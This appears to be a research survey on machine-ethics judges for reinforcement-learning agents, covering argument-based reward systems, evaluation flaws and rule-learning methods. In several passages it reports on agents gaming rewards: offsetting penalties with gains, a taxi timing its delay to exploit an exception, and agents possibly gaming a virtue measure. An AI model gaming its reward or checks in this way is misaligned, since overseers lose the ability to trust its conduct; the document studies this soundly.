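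An evaluator may be less independent of training than it appears. Singh and colleagues tested all their Craftax agents in the same environment without penalties, which made the comparison fair. But the same program set the penalties in training and counted the violations in the test. It misses a kill if a new creature takes the dead one's slot in the game's records during the same step. The agents probably did not exploit this flaw, but the test could not have revealed it if they had.

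The same experiments show why a judge needs testing in situations that differ from its training data. Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network to score episodes, using comparisons that followed a written rule. In one task, a violation was killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away, and no training episode contained more than one violation. For a game score of 40, the network gave −26.2 to an episode with one violation and −21.9 to an episode with three, so it rated the worse episode higher. It did separate clean episodes from those with a violation, so a test on ordinary play would not have exposed the fault.

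### What a verdict can be about

An independent evaluator also needs to know what to assess. Knoks and Slavkovik take four main kinds of verdict from metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies concepts common to ethics, law, self-interest and other sources of norms. The examples below concern a household during an energy shortage.

| Kind of verdict | What it assesses | Example |
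|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | An action | Filling the battery was wrong |
| Better or worse | Actions or outcomes | Storing 100 watt-hours was better than storing 500 |
| Fitting or unfitting | A response to the situation | Leaving energy because the neighbours were cold was fitting |
| Reason for or against | A fact | The neighbours' lack of heating was a reason not to store energy |

An action is either right or wrong, whereas good and bad come in degrees and leave room for neutral actions. LAJIMA's labels "moral", "neutral" and "immoral" therefore work like good and bad, while a signal that only indicates whether the agent has violated a norm is closer to right and wrong.

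Whether a response is fitting depends on what prompted it. In Knoks and Slavkovik's example, donating to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying is fitting, but donating because most doctors have brown eyes is not, even though the money does the same good.

Reasons contribute to an overall verdict without settling it. If you break a promise to meet a friend for dinner to save a drowning child, you do the right thing. But the promise was still a reason to go to dinner, which explains why you might owe your friend an apology. Knoks and Slavkovik favour methods that can explain verdicts through such reasons. AJAR's pro and con arguments can partly do this. But once another argument defeats the promise, AJAR's score and its log of active arguments no longer include it, so neither would show that an apology was due.

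### What a graded reward leaves out

Knoks and Slavkovik argue that a reward can't express right and wrong by itself because it comes in degrees. They suggest that rewards could represent how good or bad actions are, and that an action would be right if it belonged to the policy with the highest moral return. An action could then be right even if it is bad when considered alone. For example, storing energy in a building may have a small immediate downside but be part of the best policy because it leaves enough for a cold night.

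This account treats anything short of the best policy as wrong. If three policies have moral returns of 10, 9.9 and −50, only the first is right, although most people would probably call the second permissible and perhaps just slightly less generous. Designers could permit everything above a threshold of, say, 5, but the rewards alone do not determine where the threshold should be.

Conversely, replacing a yes-or-no verdict with a number lets an agent offset wrongdoing with other gains, as the delivery robot could outweigh the penalty for shoving by saving time. A single number also doesn't show the reasons behind it, because a benefit and a harm can cancel out.

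Knoks and Slavkovik apply these ideas to three earlier proposals. In "Cake or Death", an example by Abel and colleagues, an agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them, but it can ask a companion. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical. If the two possibilities are equally likely and a wrong choice earns nothing, the agent can expect 0.5 from baking, 1.5 from killing and 2 from asking first. The proposal's strength is that a separate ethical reward gives the word "moral" a clear meaning. But if the companion answers "kill", killing three people becomes the morally best action, and nothing outside the reward can show that the reward is wrong. Knoks and Slavkovik also object that the agent's policy is only incidentally moral, because the agent chose it to maximise expected reward. This seems harsh, since an agent that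 doesn't know what is right can hardly do better than ask.

Noothigattu and colleagues trained one Pac-Man policy on the game score and another on a reward inferred from demonstrations in which the player ate no ghosts. A third component chose which policy to follow at each moment. The inferred reward was about −0.97 for eating a ghost, but it was also 0.55 for eating all the dots. Knoks and Slavkovik see no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral, because the reward mixed morality with success at the game. But they accept that the word has a clear use when designers stipulate which norms are moral. Someone who stipulates a ban on eating ghosts can therefore still check the policy by counting the ghosts it eats.

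They think better of recent work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which gives each value its own reward and so allows for different kinds of moral factors. They object mainly that the ranking of values is fixed. A child's life outweighs a dinner appointment, but in another situation a promise might matter more than someone's welfare. They also object that the ranking includes success at the agent's task, which may come above some moral values, so an agent could put its task before those values exactly as its designers specified.

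### Judging an agent by its reasons

Dargasz argues that evaluators should judge an agent that acts on reasons by whether its reasons and their ranking are sound, and whether its conduct follows from them. Counting good outcomes is a natural way to test an agent that maximises a reward, but Dargasz thinks it is the wrong test for one that acts on reasons, because it assumes that only outcomes matter morally.

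In Dargasz's rescue experiment, the robot started each run near someone blocking a bridge while another person was drowning. Its rules put the rescue first, so it went ahead, and a collision had a 50% chance of pushing the person blocking the bridge off it. Dargasz repeated this 1,000 times at each level of risk.

| Chance of drowning at each step | Runs with a successful rescue | Pushes off the bridge |
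|---|---|---|
| 10% | 761 | 456 |
| 30% | 413 | 450 |

Dargasz does not count the second result as worse ethical performance. The robot acted on the same facts and the same ranking in both cases, and the moral judge who taught it that ranking did not know how likely drowning was. Dargasz also sees this constancy as an advantage. An agent trained on rewards might suddenly change its priorities when the risk rose from 10% to 11%, merely because of how someone had set the reward values.

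Someone who cares about outcomes can reply that, at the higher risk, the robot pushed someone off the bridge in 45% of runs and failed to complete the rescue in most of them. Once the judge has seen these results, ignorance of the risk no longer justifies the ranking. Dargasz accepts much of this. If the probabilities reflect the real world, bad results should prompt the judge to reconsider, and a strict ranking, like an absolute moral rule, may lead to disaster. Dargasz suggests, as one remedy, letting the robot carry out a rescue "well enough". It could then wait for the bridge to clear if its chance of success stayed above a threshold, which people would have to choose.

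An agent trained with Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' ethical embedding learned to wait. In 1,000 runs of a version with a fixed drowning time, it made a rescue in all 874 runs in which someone fell in, and it pushed nobody. The reason-based robot also made every rescue, in 631 runs, but pushed people 44 times. Dargasz fairly objects that the reward-trained agent had learned exactly how long a person in the simulator could stay afloat, which a real rescuer would not know. The comparison did not cover random drowning times, because the embedding method required predictable outcomes.

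Sound reasons are also not enough for good conduct. In another test, Dargasz trained the reason-based robot with a dangerous spot on the shore, and it rescued someone in 536 of the 537 runs in which a person fell in. When Dargasz moved the spot to a bridge, the robot succeeded in only 99 of 396. It still had the rule that it should rescue people in the water, so someone who read only its reasons would have found nothing wrong, but its rescue network kept sending it to the old spot.

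The moral judge and the robot could also share a duty but differ on how to fulfil it. For the judge, fulfilling the duty meant that the robot stayed off the bridge while anyone was on it. The robot had learned only to avoid the push, because its training penalised nothing else.

### Asking human observers

Dargasz considers the *Ethical Turing Test* a more suitable way to evaluate such agents than counting rewards. In this test, people assess whether a machine's decisions are ethically adequate. In one version, ethicists and the machine face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match theirs. The evaluation becomes circular again if the ethicist who supplied the training answers also marks the test, or if the test reuses dilemmas from training.

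Agreement with people's answers also doesn't show how the machine reached its own. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, consider such tests insufficient. They want designers to build systems that represent their norm-based decisions explicitly, so that others can verify them. Dargasz proposes showing observers the robot's reasoning alongside its behaviour, so that they could object to a missing reason or a bad ranking even when the action happened to be right.

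Verification can show that a program follows its norms, but people still have to decide whether the norms are good. Dargasz warns against leaving that decision to public opinion, which may reflect vague intuitions or passing sentiment, and suggests involving ethicists. They would bring expertise, but the choice of ethicists could affect the result.

### Why averages mislead

Singh and colleagues tried limiting violations within each episode because an average does not show whether an agent spreads its violations evenly or concentrates them in a few episodes. On a graph of average game score against average violations, all their training methods, including this one, followed roughly the same curve. Both averages depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each situation overall, not on how those actions cluster in particular episodes.

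Even the counting method can hide the worst episodes. Craftax's own achievement record includes only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode, so an agent that killed one cow would look the same as one that killed ten. Singh and colleagues therefore counted every death. The results below come from the task in which agents should not kill harmless animals.

| Training method | Episodes with at least one kill | Episodes with more than one kill |
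|---|---|---|
| Limit of one kill within each episode | 56% | 0.4% |
| Limit of half a kill on average | 48% | 1.3% |
| Fixed penalty of 1 per kill | 76% | 13.8% |

The limit within each episode prevented repeated killing best, but the limit on the average produced more episodes with no killing. Someone who thinks the first death matters most could reasonably prefer the limit on the average. The choice of statistic is therefore partly a moral judgement, and designers should make it before they see which method scores better on it.

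Agents with a limit within each episode could also observe their running totals, which might have explained their advantage. To check this, Singh and colleagues gave the same information to agents trained with fixed penalties. In the worst tenth of episodes, these agents averaged 1.12 kills, close to the 1.18 of similar agents without the information. This suggests that the advantage came from the training objective.

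Averages are still suitable when good and bad periods cancel out. In the smart grid, a yearly total may be the right measure of how much electricity a neighbourhood buys. But a warm night does not make up for a night when a sick resident had no heating.

### Testing whether good conduct lasts

Rule checks and average scores are also weak evidence of how an agent would behave if circumstances changed. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, draw on virtue ethics, which gives priority to character. They argue that rules written in advance work badly in ambiguous or changing situations, and that a single reward hides trade-offs between values and encourages gaming. They propose evaluating an agent's dispositions, or fairly stable habits, and testing whether these last when its incentives or partners change.

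For example, designers could train a building that shares energy during shortages, then raise the price at which it can sell energy or surround it with neighbours that never share. If it stopped sharing once selling paid better, its earlier sharing probably depended on the price. Designers could also change when evening starts for the self-driving taxi that delayed its pick-up until then. If the taxi adjusted its delay to match, that would be strong evidence that it was waiting for the exception.

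A good agent should still respond to changes that matter morally. A building that kept restricting its consumption after a shortage ended would be behaving consistently but pointlessly. Someone therefore has to decide before the tests which changes should affect the agent's conduct.

Ghasemi and Crowley propose a research agenda but report no experiments of their own. They describe an earlier experiment in which an agent, in a role-playing environment inspired by the game *Papers, Please*, received a penalty for departing from a template of virtuous behaviour. The agent chose the honest action more often when the penalty was stronger. But it did not interact with other learning agents, and someone still had to write a good template. They also ask whether such methods can avoid ultimately reducing ethics to a single reward. If the methods can't, an agent may learn to game the measure of virtue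 too.

### Whether people can read the judge

Many of these checks rely on people understanding the judge well enough to notice its mistakes. Chaput's thesis did not test whether argument graphs make this easier. Chaput has scheduled work on an experiment with non-specialists for 2027.

Dargasz's diagram of the robot's reasoning is easy to follow, but it contains only two rules and one ranking. Dargasz lists the clear presentation of more complex reasoning as an unsolved problem. A person may also understand each argument in a graph without seeing what the arguments imply together. For example, the faults in LAJIMA's inclusiveness judge appear only when someone works out the scores its rules can produce.

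A useful experiment would therefore test what people can do with a graph, as well as whether they find it clear. The new project's simulated garden could supply simple cases. A rose sells for 10 but reduces pollution only once it is fully grown, while a daisy sells for 2 and starts reducing pollution at once. Researchers could show people the judge's graph and ask which flower it would favour in a heavily polluted garden. They could then add a loophole to the judge, show it to separate groups as a graph, written rules or a formula, and compare how many people in each group found the loophole.

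## Why machine ethics has made little use of symbolic judges

Although machine ethics relied on logic for most of its history, it has rarely used logic to reward learning agents. In *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, part of a 2022 thesis, Chaput wrote that "this line of research has not been studied", as far as the author knew, especially in machine ethics. The claim is roughly right about judges that grade behaviour against moral values, but too strong if it includes judges that check norms.

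### Where researchers used logic instead

Earlier systems mostly used logic to make decisions. The Ethical Layer checks a robot's plans before the robot acts, and GenEth's formula picks an action in each situation. Ethicaa's agents choose their own actions and judge other agents, partly to decide whom to trust. Jiminy, an architecture by Liao and colleagues, weighs the arguments of several stakeholders, such as a user, a manufacturer and the police, to work out which actions an agent may take.

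Researchers outside machine ethics also combined arguments with reinforcement learning. *ORLA*, by Otero, Craandijk and Bex, describes two examples, neither of which uses the arguments to judge the agent. In 2013 Gao and Toni used an expert's arguments to guide an agent's exploration, so that it learned faster. MARLeME, from 2020, builds a set of ranked arguments that imitates a trained agent, so that people can study its behaviour.

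The closest precedent is the restraining bolt, which De Giacomo and colleagues used in 2019 to turn a norm written in temporal logic into an extra reward. Neufeld's theorem prover, which penalises violations, dates from the same year as Chaput's thesis. The bolt and the prover both check whether an agent has complied with norms, whereas Chaput's judges grade how well it has served a moral value. Ward's *Argumentative reward learning* combines arguments with human feedback. Its method generalises from people's preferences, which reduces their work and makes the learned reward more robust.

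### What the systematic review found

Vishwanath and colleagues searched seven databases for work on reinforcement learning and machine ethics published before 4 January 2024. They got 605 results. They report 62 relevant papers in their introduction, but 48 at the end of their account of the selection process. The second figure is probably right, because the review's tables cite 50 different papers.

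The review lists 22 papers that modify the reward function. At least three used symbolic judges: the 2021 paper on LAJIMA, the 2023 paper on AJAR by Alcaraz and colleagues, and the paper on dilemmas, in which agents received each AJAR judge's score separately. Chaput is an author of all three. Among the other papers on the list, Noothigattu and colleagues inferred rewards from demonstrations, Wu and Lin based them on a comparison of agents with average human behaviour, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set them by hand.

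Vishwanath and colleagues did not sort papers by whether a reward came from symbolic reasoning. They describe LAJIMA's judge as a reinforcement learning agent "trained with ethical values", although it is a program that applies written rules and does not learn.

Vishwanath and colleagues' search also missed relevant work. Their search terms included "machine ethics" and "value alignment" but nothing about norms, and their reference list contains neither the 2019 paper on restraining bolts nor Neufeld's theorem-prover paper. They also excluded theses, where Duval, Alcaraz and Chaput first described much of their work. They acknowledge that no review of such a scattered field is likely to be exhaustive. Their figures therefore support the claim that symbolic judges were rare, but their count of three is a minimum.

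Machine ethics has made little use of symbolic judges partly because it took up reinforcement learning late. The number of papers on reinforcement learning in the field began to rise steadily only in 2020 and peaked in 2023, the last full year covered. While logic dominated the field, there were few learning agents for a symbolic judge to reward. When Chaput wrote in 2022 that nobody had studied such judges, pairing them with learning agents had been an obvious idea for only a few years.

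### What makes symbolic judges hard to use

Researchers have documented several other obstacles, but nobody seems to have surveyed the field to find out why people chose other methods. Any claim that these obstacles caused the neglect is therefore an inference.

One likely reason is that turning a verdict into a reward loses much of logic's appeal. Engineers can prove that a program that blocks forbidden plans will follow its rules, but a reward only gives an agent an incentive to do so. Alcaraz, who helped create AJAR, makes a related criticism of the way it lets an agent balance its ethical score against success at its task. He finds this acceptable in ethics, where compromise is common, but not for norms, because complying with a norm is an obligation rather than a preference.

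Existing reasoning software is also hard to connect to a learning agent. Alcaraz found several problems with Jiminy. It selects actions before the agent acts, ignores uncertain consequences and does not return a number. Building and evaluating its argument graphs takes a lot of computation. Stakeholders must state all their arguments openly, which may expose private information and discourage them from taking part.

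Computing time matters because a learning agent needs so many verdicts. Alcaraz's taxi trained for 2 million steps. The verdicts alone would take about five and a half hours if a reasoner spent a hundredth of a second on each step, and 23 days if it spent a full second. The taxi's training took only about ten minutes with π-NoCCHIO, the architecture that adapts Jiminy's reasoning to learning agents, so this obstacle can be overcome at least when the graphs are small.

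Symbolic verdicts also tend to make rewards coarse, which can slow learning when an improvement does not cross a threshold. A LAJIMA judge bases its score on six verdicts, so the score can take at most 13 values, however finely a building adjusts its energy use. In AJAR, designers can add as many arguments as they like, and Chaput thought the experiments showed that this produced more informative rewards. AJAR's buildings learned to satisfy their judges despite coarse rewards.

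Writing the rules is probably a more serious obstacle. *Background knowledge and State of the Art* lists the usual complaints about symbolic systems: they capture exceptions poorly, cope badly with noisy data and are expensive to build, and the number of combinations can explode as people add rules. Alcaraz adds that exceptions to exceptions are especially hard to write. A manufacturer may be able to pay for this work, but ordinary users often lack the time and expertise, and may overlook something important.

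### Learning exceptions from data

Alcaraz responds by extracting part of the judge from records of behaviour. He reviewed about 35 methods for finding norms. Some look for behaviour that many agents repeat or for actions that lead to sanctions, while others search contracts and other texts for words that express duties. His own algorithm, ARIA (Argumentative Rule Induction A-star), starts with a known norm and searches for its exceptions.

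ARIA starts from a table of past cases. Each row lists facts about a situation and records whether somebody took a particular action. Every possible fact becomes an argument, and one more argument, the *target*, represents taking the action. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It begins with a graph that contains only the target.
2. It creates new graphs by adding one attack at a time. A fact can count against the action, or in favour of it by attacking an objection.
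3. It tests each graph on the past cases. For each case, it removes the arguments that are false and predicts that somebody took the action if the target is in the grounded extension.
4. It continues from the graph with the fewest wrong predictions. If two graphs tie, it prefers the one with fewer attacks.
5. It stops when a graph makes no mistakes or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds, and returns the best graph.

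Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support vector machine, a standard classification method, on six public datasets. Each algorithm learned from 70% of the cases and predicted the rest. The figures are average accuracies over ten runs.

| Dataset | Support vector machine | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| Breast cancer | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| Heart disease | 57.8% | 79.3% |
| Iris flowers | 96.0% | 93.3% |
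| Wines | 99.1% | 91.7% |
| Thyroid disease | 93.5% | 94.3% |
| Average | 89.5% | 91.5% |

ARIA's average is higher only because of the heart disease data, on which the support vector machine did unusually badly. Without that dataset, ARIA averages 93.9% and the support vector machine 95.9%. ARIA's result is still good for a method that produces a readable graph. Two variants, one with arguments about missing facts and one with arrows for support as well as attack, were almost exactly as accurate on average as the original but took longer to run.

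Alcaraz also applied ARIA to 200 cases from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The graph predicted 98.4% of the test cases correctly. In one scenario, the car can save either two people crossing legally or five crossing illegally, and the graph favours the two. ARIA's explanation is that they were crossing legally and that the number of children was the same either way. Someone who thinks the car should save the five can see which argument to dispute.

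These tests measure how well ARIA predicts decisions, not whether its graphs would make good rewards. An average accuracy of 91.5% means about one mistake in 12 cases, but a learning agent might encounter those mistakes much more often because it looks for whatever scores well. ARIA may learn bad excuses along with good ones. From records of people who went out during a lockdown, it would probably learn an exception for dog owners, but the records might not show who had adopted a dog just to use that exception.

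### Learning how to rank arguments

Experts can often list relevant arguments more easily than they can rank them. ORLA (Online Reinforcement Learning Argumentation) learns the ranking by trial and error. Otero and colleagues tested it on a simulated ball game in which three "takers" try to win the ball from four opponents. An expert had already written 39 arguments, such as "tackle the ball if you are closest to the player who has it". These can be ranked in about 2 × 10⁴⁶ ways.

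A neural network ranks the arguments by picking them one at a time, and an attack fails if the argument under attack ranks higher than its attacker. The takers then play a match, each doing what the surviving arguments recommend, and the network gets a higher reward the sooner the match ends. The table gives the average match length in seconds (shorter is better) over 1,000 matches on each size of field. The agents that learned did so only on the medium field.

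| How the takers choose their actions | Small field | Medium field | Large field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's ranking | 7.06 | 9.68 | 13.27 |
| ORLA, ranking five kinds of argument | 7.19 | 8.67 | 13.29 |
| ORLA, ranking all 39 arguments | 7.13 | 9.23 | 13.71 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.28 | 9.14 | 14.99 |
| MARLeME's imitation of the ordinary agent | 8.02 | 12.16 | 19.96 |

On the medium field, ORLA's ranking of the five kinds of argument beat the expert's by about 10%. The two rankings were almost identical, but they differed on which taker should mark an opponent. The expert had given equal weight to two rules, one choosing the taker nearest the opponent and the other choosing the taker with the best angle on a possible pass, while ORLA ranked the angle rule higher. The advantage disappeared on the other fields, but ORLA's takers still did about as well as the expert's. They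 were also easier to explain than MARLeME's imitation, in which one of the three takers chose the same action as the original only 41% of the time.

ORLA uses arguments to choose actions, so building a judge with it would require a different measure of success. Match length is a good measure of how well the takers play, but there is no similar measure of how well a judge weighs fairness against comfort. If designers had one, they could use it to reward the agent directly. Without one, they could look for the ranking of arguments that best agrees with people's verdicts on a set of cases. They should not choose the ranking that gives the agent the highest reward, because this would rank the arguments against the agent's behaviour lowest.

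### Separate communities, few benchmarks and human feedback

Knoks and Slavkovik think reinforcement learning has sidelined the philosophical work that machine ethics used to draw on. They observe that reinforcement learning researchers are increasingly interested in training agents to behave morally, but not in moral philosophy. Another community studies normative multi-agent systems, in which agents coordinate through norms that need not be moral. It has developed methods that machine ethics can use, but machine ethics is not its main interest.

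The history of AJAR suggests that this separation mattered. Chaput was working on learning agents when Alcaraz joined as an intern to develop judges based on arguments, and Christopher Leturc, a lecturer, supplied the expertise in argumentation. Few people work across these fields, even now. For example, when Alcaraz defended his thesis in March 2026, his committee of five included Slavkovik, a co-author of the systematic review, and Laetitia Matignon, a co-author of the paper on dilemmas.

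The lack of common tests makes it hard for outsiders to see whether a symbolic judge is worth the effort. Vishwanath and colleagues found that research teams rarely used the same test environments. Four papers used the game in which an agent finds rubbish in its way, but all came from one team. Researchers also tended to compare their ethical agents with agents that ignored ethics, rather than with each other's agents. The lack of common tests affects every approach in the field, so it does not explain why symbolic judges in particular were rare.

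Some researchers probably chose human feedback instead, because people can say which of two runs they prefer without writing any rules. Knoks and Slavkovik call human feedback the standard approach to training "moral" agents, and cite a suggestion by Conitzer and colleagues that it is becoming dominant. They complain that researchers often use it without asking whether the feedback is suitable. Developers can now also write rubrics in ordinary language for language models to apply, but this option came too late to explain why so few people had tried symbolic judges by 2022.

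Knoks and Slavkovik also point out that moral behaviour learned from feedback does not carry over to new environments, and that people expect better justifications from machines than from one another. Someone who serves a vegan lunch can just say that it seemed right, but the same answer from a machine would be less convincing. That expectation is still a reason to want a judge whose reasoning people can inspect.

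### Is the subject still little studied?

Interest in combining logic with learning has grown. In *Between Rules and Reasoning*, an invited talk at a machine ethics workshop, Tennant (2026) called the tension between learning and formal constraints the field's central challenge and argued that neither extreme had succeeded alone. The 2025 paper on ordered restraining bolts by Neufeld and colleagues was a distinguished paper at IJCAI, a major AI conference. That paper and Alcaraz's work on π-NoCCHIO and norm avoidance make symbolic judges of norms a small but established line of research.

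Judges that grade behaviour against moral values have received less attention. The main current project is ECIÉA, led by a team at LIRIS, a computer science laboratory in Lyon. It combines argument graphs with reinforcement learning, and the team plans to rebuild AJAR with arguments of graded strength. Chaput is one of the project's four researchers. The project runs from January 2026 to December 2027, according to LIRIS's *ECIÉA* page.

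One common method of grading sets an argument's strength to 1/(1 + the total strength of its attackers). In the earlier example, C attacks B and B attacks A. C has no attackers, so its strength is 1. B's strength is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and A's is 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. AJAR currently accepts A completely, as it would if A had no attackers. But grading alone would not remove thresholds, because an argument such as "consumed 10% more than the average" would still be either true or false. Designers would also have to make its initial strength depend on how much the building consumed.

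The project's simulated garden is an open-source test environment called Ethical Gardeners. Its moral values come from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as ending poverty and protecting ecosystems. Chaput chose these goals partly because they already have detailed definitions, which designers can use in place of an expert's knowledge when writing arguments. The values conflict, since a gardener who picks a flower earns money but loses a plant that was reducing pollution.

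In January 2026 the environment still used mathematical formulas as rewards, and the argument-based ones were due to come from a student project that year. The biodiversity formula shows why a better judge would be useful. It uses the Shannon index, which depends only on each species' share of the flowers, so a garden with one rose, one lily and one daisy scores as well as one with a hundred of each. An argument graph could include the objection that the garden is nearly empty, but only if someone had thought of that objection.

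This second kind of judge therefore remains little studied in late 2026. Nearly all the work on it comes from Chaput, Alcaraz and their collaborators, and no other group appears to have repeated their experiments. No one seems to have compared such a judge with human feedback or a language-model judge in the same environment. Ethical Gardeners would suit such a comparison, because it is much simpler than the smart grid and anyone can download it.
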